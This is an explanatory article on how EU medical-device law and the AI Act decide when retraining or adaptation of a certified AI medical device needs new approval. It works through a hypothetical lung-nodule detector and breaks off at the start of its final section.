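# AI medical devices that change after certification: EU rules on significant change and substantial modification

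## What is an adaptive AI medical device, and which EU laws govern it?

An AI medical device is software, or equipment containing software, that uses a trained model for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. Before selling one in the European Union, the manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence and issues a certificate. The device is adaptive if its model can change after conformity assessment, either because the manufacturer retrains it or because it keeps adjusting itself in use. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, determine which of those changes need a new approval. For laboratory tests, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) applies instead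 of the MDR.

Certification relies on tests of one version of the model. The manufacturer runs that version on cases with known answers and submits the error counts. Retraining replaces the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an image into an output, so the submitted results no longer apply to the version in use. The new version can do worse on some patients even if its average performance improves. Forbidding all changes would not solve the problem, because a model that never changes can lose accuracy as hospitals buy new scanners and patient populations shift, even while its certificate stays valid.

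### Three ways a model can change

A locked model's parameters stay fixed in use until the manufacturer releases a new version. The manufacturer may retrain it every few months, but each version has a number and a date, and someone can test it before it is used on patients.

A manufacturer can also adapt a model to a particular hospital, whose scanners and patients differ from those in the original tests. This may involve retraining the model on local images or only changing a setting. Either way, fifty hospitals may end up using fifty variants, and good results at one are weak evidence about the rest.

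A continuously learning model changes its own parameters or behaviour during use, without a new release by the manufacturer. Testing before sale cannot cover every later state of the model, so approval would have to rest on limits to the learning and on monitoring. The model can also reinforce its own mistakes, for example if it learns from reports that radiologists wrote after seeing its alerts.

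### A lung-nodule detector and four changes to it

One hypothetical device is software that flags suspected lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers, on adults' chest X-rays. Its certification is based on a sensitivity of 92% (the share of X-rays with a nodule that it flags) and a specificity of 88% (the share of X-rays without a nodule that it does not flag). If 10,000 adults have an X-ray and 100 of them have a nodule, software with those rates would find 92 nodules, miss 8 and raise 1,188 false alerts.

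The manufacturer has four changes in mind:

- Change A: quarterly retraining on data of the same kind. The manufacturer releases the new version only if sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 86%.
- Change B: automatic adjustment of the alert threshold at each hospital, within set limits.
- Change C: a retraining that yields 89% sensitivity.
- Change D: extension of the device to children.

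The floors in Change A are two percentage points below the certified figures, so a new version can be released even if it performs slightly worse than the one the notified body assessed. At the floors, the same 10,000 X-rays would give 10 missed nodules and 1,386 false alerts. Change C falls one point below the sensitivity floor, which could be noise if the test set is small. If the set has 300 X-rays with nodules, for example, a measured sensitivity of 92% is consistent with a true value between roughly 88% and 95%, so a numerical limit is of little use without a rule on how to measure performance against it.

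In Change B, the model gives each X-ray a score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more nodules but also produces more false alerts. The model's parameters stay the same, but the device's behaviour changes during use without a new release, so Change B is both a narrow form of continuous learning and an adaptation to one hospital. Change D alters the intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for and on whom it is used, and might leave the model unchanged. The original tests included no children.

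### How the MDR certifies a device

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), which determine how closely a notified body examines them. Under Rule 11, which covers software, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that the current wording leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. The lung-nodule detector is in at least class IIa, and arguably a higher class because a missed cancer can be fatal.

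The manufacturer maintains a quality management system, which governs how it designs, tests and monitors its products, and compiles technical documentation that includes the clinical evidence. On the usual route, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the documentation, on a sampling basis for classes IIa and IIb. It then issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and keeps collecting data on how the product performs. A revision of the MDR that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would replace the five-year limit with periodic reviews and add new rules on change control.

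Hospitals that build devices for their own patients are exempt from much of this. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make and use a device in-house without a notified body or a CE mark. Among other conditions, the device must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, there must be no equivalent product on the market that meets the patients' needs equally well, and the institution may not transfer the device to another legal entity. According to Gleiss Lutz, the proposed revision would loosen the ban on transfers where a transfer is in the interest of public health. The exemption does not cover Change B, because the hospital where the adjustment takes place did not make the device.

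### When the AI Act applies as well

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product's conformity. The lung-nodule software meets both conditions because it is a medical device under the MDR, which is on the list, and it needs a notified body. It would meet them with a locked model too, because Article 6(1) applies whether or not the system learns. Article 6(1) does not cover Class I software that needs no notified body or, by the same reasoning, a device that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR.

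High-risk AI systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that how directly these requirements apply depends on which section of Annex I lists the law governing the product. The Act's full high-risk framework applies directly to products in Section A, including medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers have to write the AI requirements into the law for that sector.

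Manufacturers of medical devices do not need a second certification for the AI Act. Under Article 43(3) of the Act, they follow the MDR procedure, which includes the assessment of the AI requirements. The current wording of that paragraph comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, a set of amendments better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It allows notified bodies under the MDR to assess high-risk AI systems if the authorities have already checked those bodies against certain criteria in the AI Act, such as independence and technical competence. The notified bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

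Notified bodies are designated by code. One code covers systems that process images and video, and a separate one covers "AI systems that learn from their environment". A notified body with the right codes for a locked lung-nodule detector may therefore lack the code for a version that learns in use.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the lung-nodule detector yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed their start for AI systems in products under Annex I by twelve months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the Act's other high-risk group, which includes systems for recruitment and law enforcement, it set the start at 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's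 *AI Act* (2026) press release, and it entered into force on 27 July. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly from that day on. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that later units of the same type and model are also exempt if one unit was lawfully sold before that date and the design stays the same. If the manufacturer sells the lung-nodule detector in 2027, a later change may therefore decide whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to it. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could include software for public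 hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

### The proposed move to Section B

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and the IVDR (procedure 2025/0404(COD); European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, moving both regulations from Section A to Section B. Detectors like the one in the example would still be classed as high-risk, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and Article 43 would no longer apply to them directly. Instead, according to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it adopted secondary legislation under the MDR.

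Manufacturers supported the move. The trade association MedTech Europe, in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, gave the example of a company whose AI software helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires that company to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety over the product's life, and MedTech Europe argued that a separate pathway for the AI part would duplicate this work without adding a meaningful safety check. The argument is strongest on clinical performance and weaker on matters such as the governance of training data, where the AI Act has detailed requirements and the MDR has only general ones. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against the move, saying that devices would carry the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would not close the gap.

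Parliament took up the idea of moving the Section A products to Section B in its amendments to the Digital Omnibus on 26 March 2026. Amendment 44 would have made the change, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese institute IPN. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly, and MedTech Europe later conceded that the Council's position had prevailed. The deal the two institutions reached on 7 May 2026 moved only machinery and left medical devices in Section A.

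The new Article 2(13) of the AI Act gives medical devices a smaller concession. It allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires the Commission to specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These limits could spare manufacturers some duplicate paperwork, but they cannot remove the duty to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", the AI Act's term for certain unforeseen changes, because that duty is in Article 43, which Article 2(13) does not cover.

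After the May deal, medical devices could still be excluded from most of the AI Act. The deal settled the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's MDR proposal, with its own amendment to Annex I, stayed before Parliament and the Council. Gleiss Lutz was therefore premature in concluding from the deal that the exclusion would not happen. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected the MDR revision to become the main forum for the question. On 30 September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned health ministers against a "sector exit" from the AI Act through the MDR reform (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of its members work as notified bodies and have a commercial interest in more testing, but the warning shows that the move was still under discussion.

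Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its version largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband objected the same day to exemptions from the AI Act. The committee therefore seems to have kept at least part of the move, though perhaps not in the Commission's wording. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which refused the move in May, must also agree before the revision becomes law.

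The proposal also contains a less obvious way out of the AI Act. It would rewrite Rule 11 so that much diagnostic software starts in class I, with exceptions that put riskier products in higher classes. Software that stayed in class I would generally not need a notified body, and in that case it would not meet the second condition of Article 6(1), whichever section of Annex I listed the MDR. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would stay in class I, because the exceptions are so broad that use in "non-serious situations" could be enough for class IIa. Software that detects possible lung cancers would be unlikely to stay in class I.

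## When does the Medical Devices Regulation require approval of a change?

The MDR already applies to the lung-nodule detector, but the regulation has no single rule on changes. The test that applies depends on the device's risk class, who makes the change, and whether the certificate predates the MDR.

### Changes by the manufacturer

Most software manufacturers get their certificates under Annex IX of the MDR, which contains two tests for changes. The first, in section 2.4, concerns the quality management system and applies to devices in classes IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer must tell its notified body about any planned "substantial changes" to that system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body assesses the plan, decides whether another audit is needed and, if it approves, issues a supplement to the certificate. The MDR does not define "substantial". A new procedure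 for retraining models would plausibly count, but retraining a model again under a procedure the notified body has already approved probably would not.

Under Section 4.10, a change to the device itself needs the notified body's approval in advance if it "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or the conditions prescribed for its use. The notified body also decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This test is strict for a retrained model because higher accuracy is also an effect on performance, so a manufacturer cannot skip approval by showing that the new version scores better.

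However, section 4.10 covers only devices that have their own certificate for the technical documentation, namely class III devices and most class IIb implants. For other devices in classes IIa and IIb, section 2.3 requires the notified body to examine a sample of the documentation under sections 4.4 to 4.8, but not section 4.10. Read literally, Annex IX lets the manufacturer of a class IIa detector release a retrained model without approval, as long as the quality system and the device range stay substantially the same.

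Annex VII, which sets the requirements for notified bodies, narrows this gap. Under section 4.9, a notified body must have procedures and contracts that deal with changes to a device's approved design, its intended use and the claims made for it. Manufacturers must submit plans for such changes for prior approval, and the notified body must have a method for judging how significant each change is. A class IIa manufacturer's reporting duties therefore depend partly on its contract, and two notified bodies can treat the same retraining differently. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the planned revision of the MDR, lists "diverging practices across the EU" among the reasons certification is inefficient.

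Even when a change needs no approval, the manufacturer has to update the technical documentation and the risk analysis. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices*, the manufacturer must also have sufficient evidence that the device achieves its intended purpose for as long as it is on the market.

### Changes by a hospital or another company

Article 16 of the MDR places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that retrained the detector on its own images without the manufacturer's involvement could therefore need a separate conformity assessment.

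There are two exceptions. Someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose does not become its manufacturer. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of adapting a machine-learning bionic eye to restore one patient's sight. A hospital that meets the conditions for in-house devices in Article 5(5) can also modify a device for use on many patients. One condition is that no equivalent device on the market meets those patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. This would be hard to show while the unmodified detector is for sale, unless the hospital had evidence that the detector performs poorly on its patients.

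The manufacturer can also plan for local retraining. RAPS describes users training a local model on extra blood measurements under the manufacturer's protocol, after the manufacturer has shown that those measurements work as inputs. In some arrangements, the user can restore an earlier state of the model or the factory default. If the notified body assessed the protocol and the hospital follows it, the manufacturer has a good argument that the local variants are still its own certified device. If the hospital departs from the protocol, Article 16 applies again.

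### Devices certified under the older directives

The MDR replaced two directives on 26 May 2021, and Article 120 lets manufacturers keep selling many devices that qualified under them. This right ends on 31 December 2027 for class III devices and most class IIb implants, and on 31 December 2028 for the rest. It ends earlier if the manufacturer makes a "significant change" to the design or intended purpose.

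The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the member states' authorities, explained this test in its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, 2023). The guidance is not legally binding. To meet the test, a change must be significant and must concern the design or the intended purpose. If a change does not meet it, the manufacturer has to document why. The notified body can confirm in writing that the old certificate remains valid, but it cannot issue a new or supplemented one.

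If the lung-nodule detector had a certificate from 2020, the manufacturer could not sell a version with a significant change until it had a full MDR certificate, though it could keep selling the old version until the deadline. Corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted are exempt, so a retraining that fixed a dangerous fault could go ahead if the authority had assessed and accepted it.

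### The software flowchart

For software, MDCG provides a flowchart with five questions, known as Chart C. A single "yes" makes the change significant:

- Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
- Does a closed-loop algorithm replace input that the user previously had to give?
- Does the software gain a new interface, a new medical function or a new way to connect to other systems, or does it display data differently?
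- Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

MDCG's examples of non-significant changes include security updates, shorter delays, additional languages and bug fixes that return the device to its original specification. These changes are non-significant only if the balance of benefit and risk does not get worse. Its examples of significant changes are a move from keyboard to touchscreen, a new format for medical data, and a switch from Windows 10 to Windows 11 that requires modifications to the device's software.

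None of the examples is a retrained model, and the guidance is inconsistent on algorithms. Any change of an algorithm is significant under the flowchart, but under the accompanying text it is significant only if it affects the device's operating principles or control and may alter the diagnosis or therapy. The text's examples of non-significant changes include an algorithm change that leaves diagnosis and treatment unaltered.

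A manufacturer would have a weak argument for saying that retraining a diagnostic device changes only its parameters and not its algorithm, because the parameters determine which patients get an alert. Suppose the old and new versions of the detector both find 92 of 100 nodules. If each misses a different 8, the result changes for 16 patients, although the sensitivity is the same. Retraining is also hard to classify as a bug fix. When accuracy drops because a hospital has bought new scanners, the software still works as specified and only the images have changed.

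MDCG wrote the guidance for devices with older certificates and explicitly excluded how notified bodies assess changes to an approved design. Manufacturers often use Chart C for MDR-certified devices anyway, probably because Annex IX has no software examples. The chart's origins also make it look more general than it is. The Swiss certification company SQS writes in its *MDCG 2020-3* that the flowcharts derive from a 2014 guide on reporting design changes to notified bodies, and that Chart C also draws on the MDR's rules on product identifiers. Those rules require a new identifier when a modification, such as a new or modified algorithm, changes the software's original performance.

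Chart C works reasonably well as a checklist for deciding when to contact the notified body, but it cannot settle whether a change to an MDR-certified device needs approval. A "yes" ends an older device's transitional rights, whereas for an MDR-certified device it may lead only to a supplement to the certificate. Even if all five answers are "no", the change may still be one that "could affect" performance under section 4.10.

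### What notified bodies say about continuously learning devices

All these rules assume that someone plans a change and can describe it before it happens, which does not fit a continuously learning model. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* that conformity assessment traditionally depended on a device reproducing the same result.

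*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a questionnaire for manufacturers by the notified bodies' European association, Team-NB, and the German alliance IG-NB. It states that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that update their models through "in-field self-learning mechanisms". Notified bodies currently do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to ensure that they operate safely "within the scope of the validation described in the technical documentation".

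The refusal is conditional, because a manufacturer can still get a certificate if it limits the learning so that the device always stays within the range the manufacturer has tested. This is feasible for one adjustable number but very hard for a network with millions of free parameters. Team-NB and IG-NB add that changes through learning may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment "if they exceed a threshold", but they do not specify the threshold, so the notified body decides each case.

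The quoted wording comes from version 1, adopted in November 2024. Version 1.1 followed in December 2024, and Team-NB (2026) still listed it as active on 30 June 2026. Version 1 does not cover the AI Act's specific requirements, which the two associations plan to add in a later revision.

The German technology association VDE describes the AI devices on regulated markets as generally static, or locked. In *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, VDE proposes an "anticipatory" conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan states which changes the manufacturer will make, how it will test each one and what limits apply. The MDR currently neither mentions PCCPs nor forbids a notified body to assess one. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under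 AI Act* that MDCG has since addressed predetermined changes in its joint guidance on the MDR and the AI Act.

### The four changes under current law

Whether change A, the quarterly retraining, needs approval each time depends on the detector's risk class. If the detector is in class III, section 4.10 requires approval for each new version, up to four times a year, because any retraining could affect performance. In class IIa or IIb, the manufacturer can ask the notified body to approve the retraining procedure once, as part of the quality system, and then agree on what to report after each release. The minimums of 90% sensitivity and 86% specificity would help in that negotiation but have no legal force of their own. If the detector has a pre-2021 certificate, even the first retraining would probably be a significant change.

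Whether Change B, the automatic threshold adjustment, needs approval depends mainly on when the manufacturer adds the feature. If the original assessment covered it and the manufacturer tested the detector at both ends of the permitted range, an adjustment within that range is normal operation of the certified device. Notified bodies say they can certify this kind of bounded learning. In their questionnaire, they ask whether the manufacturer has defined operational limits and how it ensures that the system stays within them. Adding the feature after the original assessment, however, changes how the device decides when to raise an alert. If hospital staff previously had to set the threshold by hand, it also replaces user input with an algorithm, which is a significant change under Chart C. A hospital that overrode the limits could become the manufacturer under Article 16.

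Change C, the version with 89% sensitivity, needs approval in class III. It very likely needs approval in the lower classes too, since the manufacturer would have to change the performance claims on which the certification was based. The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity, so the notified body would have to weigh the lost sensitivity against any gain. For example, if specificity rose from 88% to 93%, screening 10,000 adults of whom 100 have a nodule would produce 495 fewer false alerts and 3 more missed nodules. Whether that is acceptable is a clinical question. Without such a gain, the manufacturer would have little to justify the missed cancers.

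Change D, the extension to children, most clearly requires approval because it alters the intended purpose and the conditions of use. The notified body has to approve it whatever the device's class, on the basis of clinical evidence from children. MDCG lists adding a target population as a significant change. Restricting the population is not a significant change, so a manufacturer that removed a patient group from the instructions of an older device would keep its transitional rights.

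### The change rules in the proposed revision

The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would replace these rules with three tiers of changes. The manufacturer could make some changes without telling the notified body beforehand. It would have to give notice of others but could go ahead without approval. The rest would need prior approval. The manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which US law already provides for.

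Change A is an obvious candidate for such a plan. The manufacturer would specify the training data, the test set and the two floors, and the notified body would examine them once instead of after every retraining. The plan could also cover Change B if it fixed the range of thresholds and the data that trigger an adjustment. Change C would fall outside the plan because it falls below the sensitivity floor, so the manufacturer would have to drop it or seek approval. Change D would still need approval because the original evidence does not cover children.

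The tiers would most help manufacturers in classes IIa and IIb, who now depend on their contracts to know what they must report. The help would not be immediate, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their documented procedures for assessing changes, along with many contracts, to apply the new categories consistently. The Commission has also drafted a separate implementing regulation on notified bodies. It would not have to wait for the revision to adopt it, because Article 36(3) of the MDR allows such rules where notified bodies interpret their requirements differently.

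The revision is still a bill. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version with what RAPS calls "certain changes" to the Commission's text, but the full Parliament has yet to vote. Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing, according to a summary of the bill by the European Parliament (2025), so the tiers and the PCCP could still change in their negotiations. Manufacturers have to follow the existing rules until the revision becomes law and starts to apply.

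## When is a change a substantial modification under the AI Act?

From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer of the lung-nodule detector will have to assess each change under the AI Act as well as the MDR. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, even if only the hospital that already uses the system will keep using it. Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on what the manufacturer planned before the first sale.

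### The definition

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name, here the manufacturer. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify its intended purpose. The July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

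"Affect" is a vague word, because the high-risk requirements contain almost no numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. If the detector's sensitivity fell from 92% to 91%, its accuracy might still be appropriate, but the declared figure would be wrong. Technical standards could eventually supply benchmarks, but in October 2026 the European Parliament counted only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

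Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the AI Act's concept of substantial modification to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law. The Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard is different or the risk higher. Retraining that only improved the detector would not make it a new product under that test, but it might still count as a substantial modification under Article 3(23), which does not mention risk. When a new conformity assessment is needed, the Blue Guide lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents for aspects the modification did not affect.

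The recital that explains the rule is broader than the definition. On the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital cannot override an article, but a cautious notified body could still rely on this one when unsure about a platform update.

### Changes planned in advance

For systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale, Article 43(4) does not treat changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires a detailed description of the changes and the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

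To meet this requirement for Change B, the automatic threshold adjustment, the manufacturer would plausibly need to give the permitted range, the data that trigger an adjustment, and the expected sensitivity and specificity at both ends of the range. It should also describe what happens when a check fails, such as a return to the certified threshold. A statement that the detector will improve with use would not be enough.

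If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to design it to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loop. Change B could easily create one. Radiologists may look harder at X-rays with an alert, so they find more of the nodules there and overlook more on X-rays without one. If the software treats their reports as the truth, it counts some of its own misses as correct results, so it raises the threshold and gives fewer alerts. One remedy is to have radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the software's output.

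### Planned retraining of a locked model

The exemption does not apply to Change A, the quarterly retraining, because Recital 128 explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which a locked model does not do.

The manufacturer can instead rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. If the initial assessment included the retraining procedure and its limits, a new version within those limits is not a substantial modification and needs no exemption.

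On the manufacturer's reading, the definition already excludes every planned change, but the exemption for learning systems still has a purpose. Nobody can describe each change a learning model will make, and Article 43(4) confirms that limits set in advance are enough, provided they are on file. A notified body could reasonably object that this reading makes the exemption redundant, since lawyers generally assume that each provision has a purpose, and infer that only learning systems can benefit from planning. But that would be odd, because a model that changed itself inside a hospital would get easier treatment than one the manufacturer tested before every release.

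CERRE's paper supports the manufacturer's reading, because it treats changes anticipated in the initial assessment and the exemption for continuous learning as two separate ways for a change to avoid counting as a substantial modification. But it also lists routine retraining on new data of the same kind among the ambiguous cases. The manufacturer of a locked model would still do well to file a plan under Annex IV, point 2(f), because nothing in that point limits it to systems that continue to learn.

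### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A hospital that retrained the detector on its own images, in a way the manufacturer had not planned for, would probably have to arrange a new conformity assessment. It would not have to do so if it only moved the alert threshold within a range that the manufacturer had planned for in the original assessment.

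The original manufacturer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) obliges it to give the hospital the necessary information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but this is of little use for a detector that is already high-risk. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to oblige the hospital to tell the manufacturer about the modification. The manufacturer might find out only when the hospital asks for documents.

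Hospitals that meet the MDR's conditions for in-house devices may fall outside Article 25. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the MDCG and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, confirmed that in-house devices are not high-risk (MDCG, 2025). If the hospital's modified detector qualified as an in-house device, Article 25(1)(b) would not apply. The two groups plan further guidance on in-house AI.

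### What the joint guidance adds

MDCG 2025-6 is a question-and-answer document from June 2025, which MDCG and the Board intend to keep updating. Question 29 leaves open whether substantial modifications will match the changes that require a new assessment under the MDR. MDCG and the Board call substantial modification "an autonomous concept" of the AI Act and put off applying it to medical devices until the Commission has published guidelines.

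The answer to question 30 goes much further. Under that answer, a change that the manufacturer pre-determined and the initial conformity assessment covered is not a substantial modification. It also "should not be understood as a change to the certified medical device" under section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR, which requires prior approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The answer begins with devices that continue to learn, but its conclusion covers high-risk devices in general, so it also helps manufacturers of locked models.

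The manufacturer's plan must specify the changes clearly, state the performance expected at the start, and explain how the manufacturer will validate and manage changes after sale. Under question 24, the clinical evaluation of a learning device has to take the planned changes into account, so evidence on the starting version alone is unlikely to be enough. Under question 5, monitoring after sale is "key" for such devices, and manufacturers should tell users, and where necessary notified bodies, about updates.

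### Can guidance change the meaning of the MDR?

The answers to questions 29 and 30 are hard to reconcile. If substantial modification is a concept of the AI Act alone, showing that a change is not a substantial modification does not establish how the MDR treats it. Article 43(4) does not mention section 4.10, and section 4.10 has no exception for planned changes.

Hogan Lovells welcomes the interpretation but doubts that every notified body will follow it. The guidance is not binding, and the firm notes that case law from the EU's Court of Justice has increased notified bodies' liability risk. A notified body that let a planned change through could later be accused of skipping an assessment that section 4.10 required. The firm also sees a problem in Annex I, section 17.1, of the MDR, which requires software to be repeatable. If that means software must always give the same output for the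 same input, a continuously learning device cannot comply, whatever changes its manufacturer has planned.

A better argument for the same conclusion does not depend on the AI Act. Section 4.10 concerns changes to the "approved device". If the notified body examined the retraining plan and certified it with the detector, retraining within the plan carries out what the notified body approved. This argument is strong when the plan is narrow and has fixed tests and limits, but weak when the plan lets the manufacturer decide later what to change.

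So the guidance helps a notified body that already wants to accept such a plan, but it cannot compel a reluctant one or protect either in court. A manufacturer would be safer if the certificate or assessment report explicitly named the plan. The contract with the notified body matters more for a class IIa detector, which section 4.10 does not directly cover.

### Devices already on sale in August 2028

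Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. In question 31, MDCG and the Board give 2 August 2027 as the date from which a significant change ends this exemption, but the July 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 August 2028.

They also treated each individual product as placed on the market separately, so a copy of the detector sold after the deadline would have had to comply even if its design was old. Recital 39 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Official Journal of the European Union) now exempts such copies. They had to apply Article 111(2) "by analogy" because it originally referred to August 2026, a year before the high-risk rules for devices were due to start. The new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints alongside the old, refers to the date on which the high-risk chapter applies,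 so no analogy is needed.

According to a recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a significant change is "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. "Significant" therefore does not have its MDR meaning here. The recital covers changes in "design or intended purpose", while the article mentions only design. A manufacturer that extended an older detector to children without changing the software could therefore argue that the detector was still exempt, though the recital supports the opposite reading.

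Planned changes are a harder problem for these older devices. The Act defines a conformity assessment as showing that a system meets the Act's own high-risk requirements. A detector certified only under the MDR in 2027 has never had one, so on a literal reading its manufacturer had no assessment in which to plan changes. On that reading, the first retraining after 2 August 2028 that affected compliance would end the exemption, even if the notified body had examined the retraining plan under the MDR. The manufacturer could argue that equivalence "in substance" is enough for the MDR plan to count. Neither the Act nor the joint guidance settles the point. Changes made before 2 August 2028 do not end the exemption, so manufacturers have a reason to release them early.

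### Proposals for a clearer threshold

Article 96(1)(c) of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. Interoperable Europe's official notice *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026) announced guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing the guidelines on substantial modification. The only new deadline on the European Commission's *Article 96* page is 1 August 2027, for separate guidelines on how manufacturers can combine the Act's procedures with those under product laws such as the MDR.

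CERRE's paper proposes what the guidelines could contain. Compliance would be likely to be affected if a change:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly alters how well the system does its job
- significantly alters properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability

Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible, as could lists of changes that do and do not qualify. The paper suggests MDCG's software flowchart for older devices as one model. The paper also includes organisational changes among those that can alter risk. For instance, if a hospital stopped having a radiologist check the detector's results, the risk to patients would change even if the software stayed the same.

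The paper argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. It belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from this approach, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The paper acknowledges that many small updates can add up to a large one, and suggests checking their combined effect periodically.

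Its hospital example shows a problem that testing each system alone would miss. Four AI systems from different vendors work in sequence. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score feeds into a second that advises on anaesthetic doses. The third monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with a more sensitive alarm for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, to avoid too many alarms. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds.

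The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the vendors of the anaesthesia and ward systems validated their products on the old scores. The ward system may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it. For example, an elderly patient who moves from the high-risk to the low-risk group gets a less sensitive alarm.

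The example is hypothetical but plausible. The Act addresses such cases mainly after the event, by requiring monitoring after sale to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A plan could also require the vendor to warn hospitals and the vendors of connected systems before it changes what a score means.

### The four changes under the AI Act

Suppose that the detector first goes on sale after 2 August 2028, with a conformity assessment that covers the AI Act's requirements.

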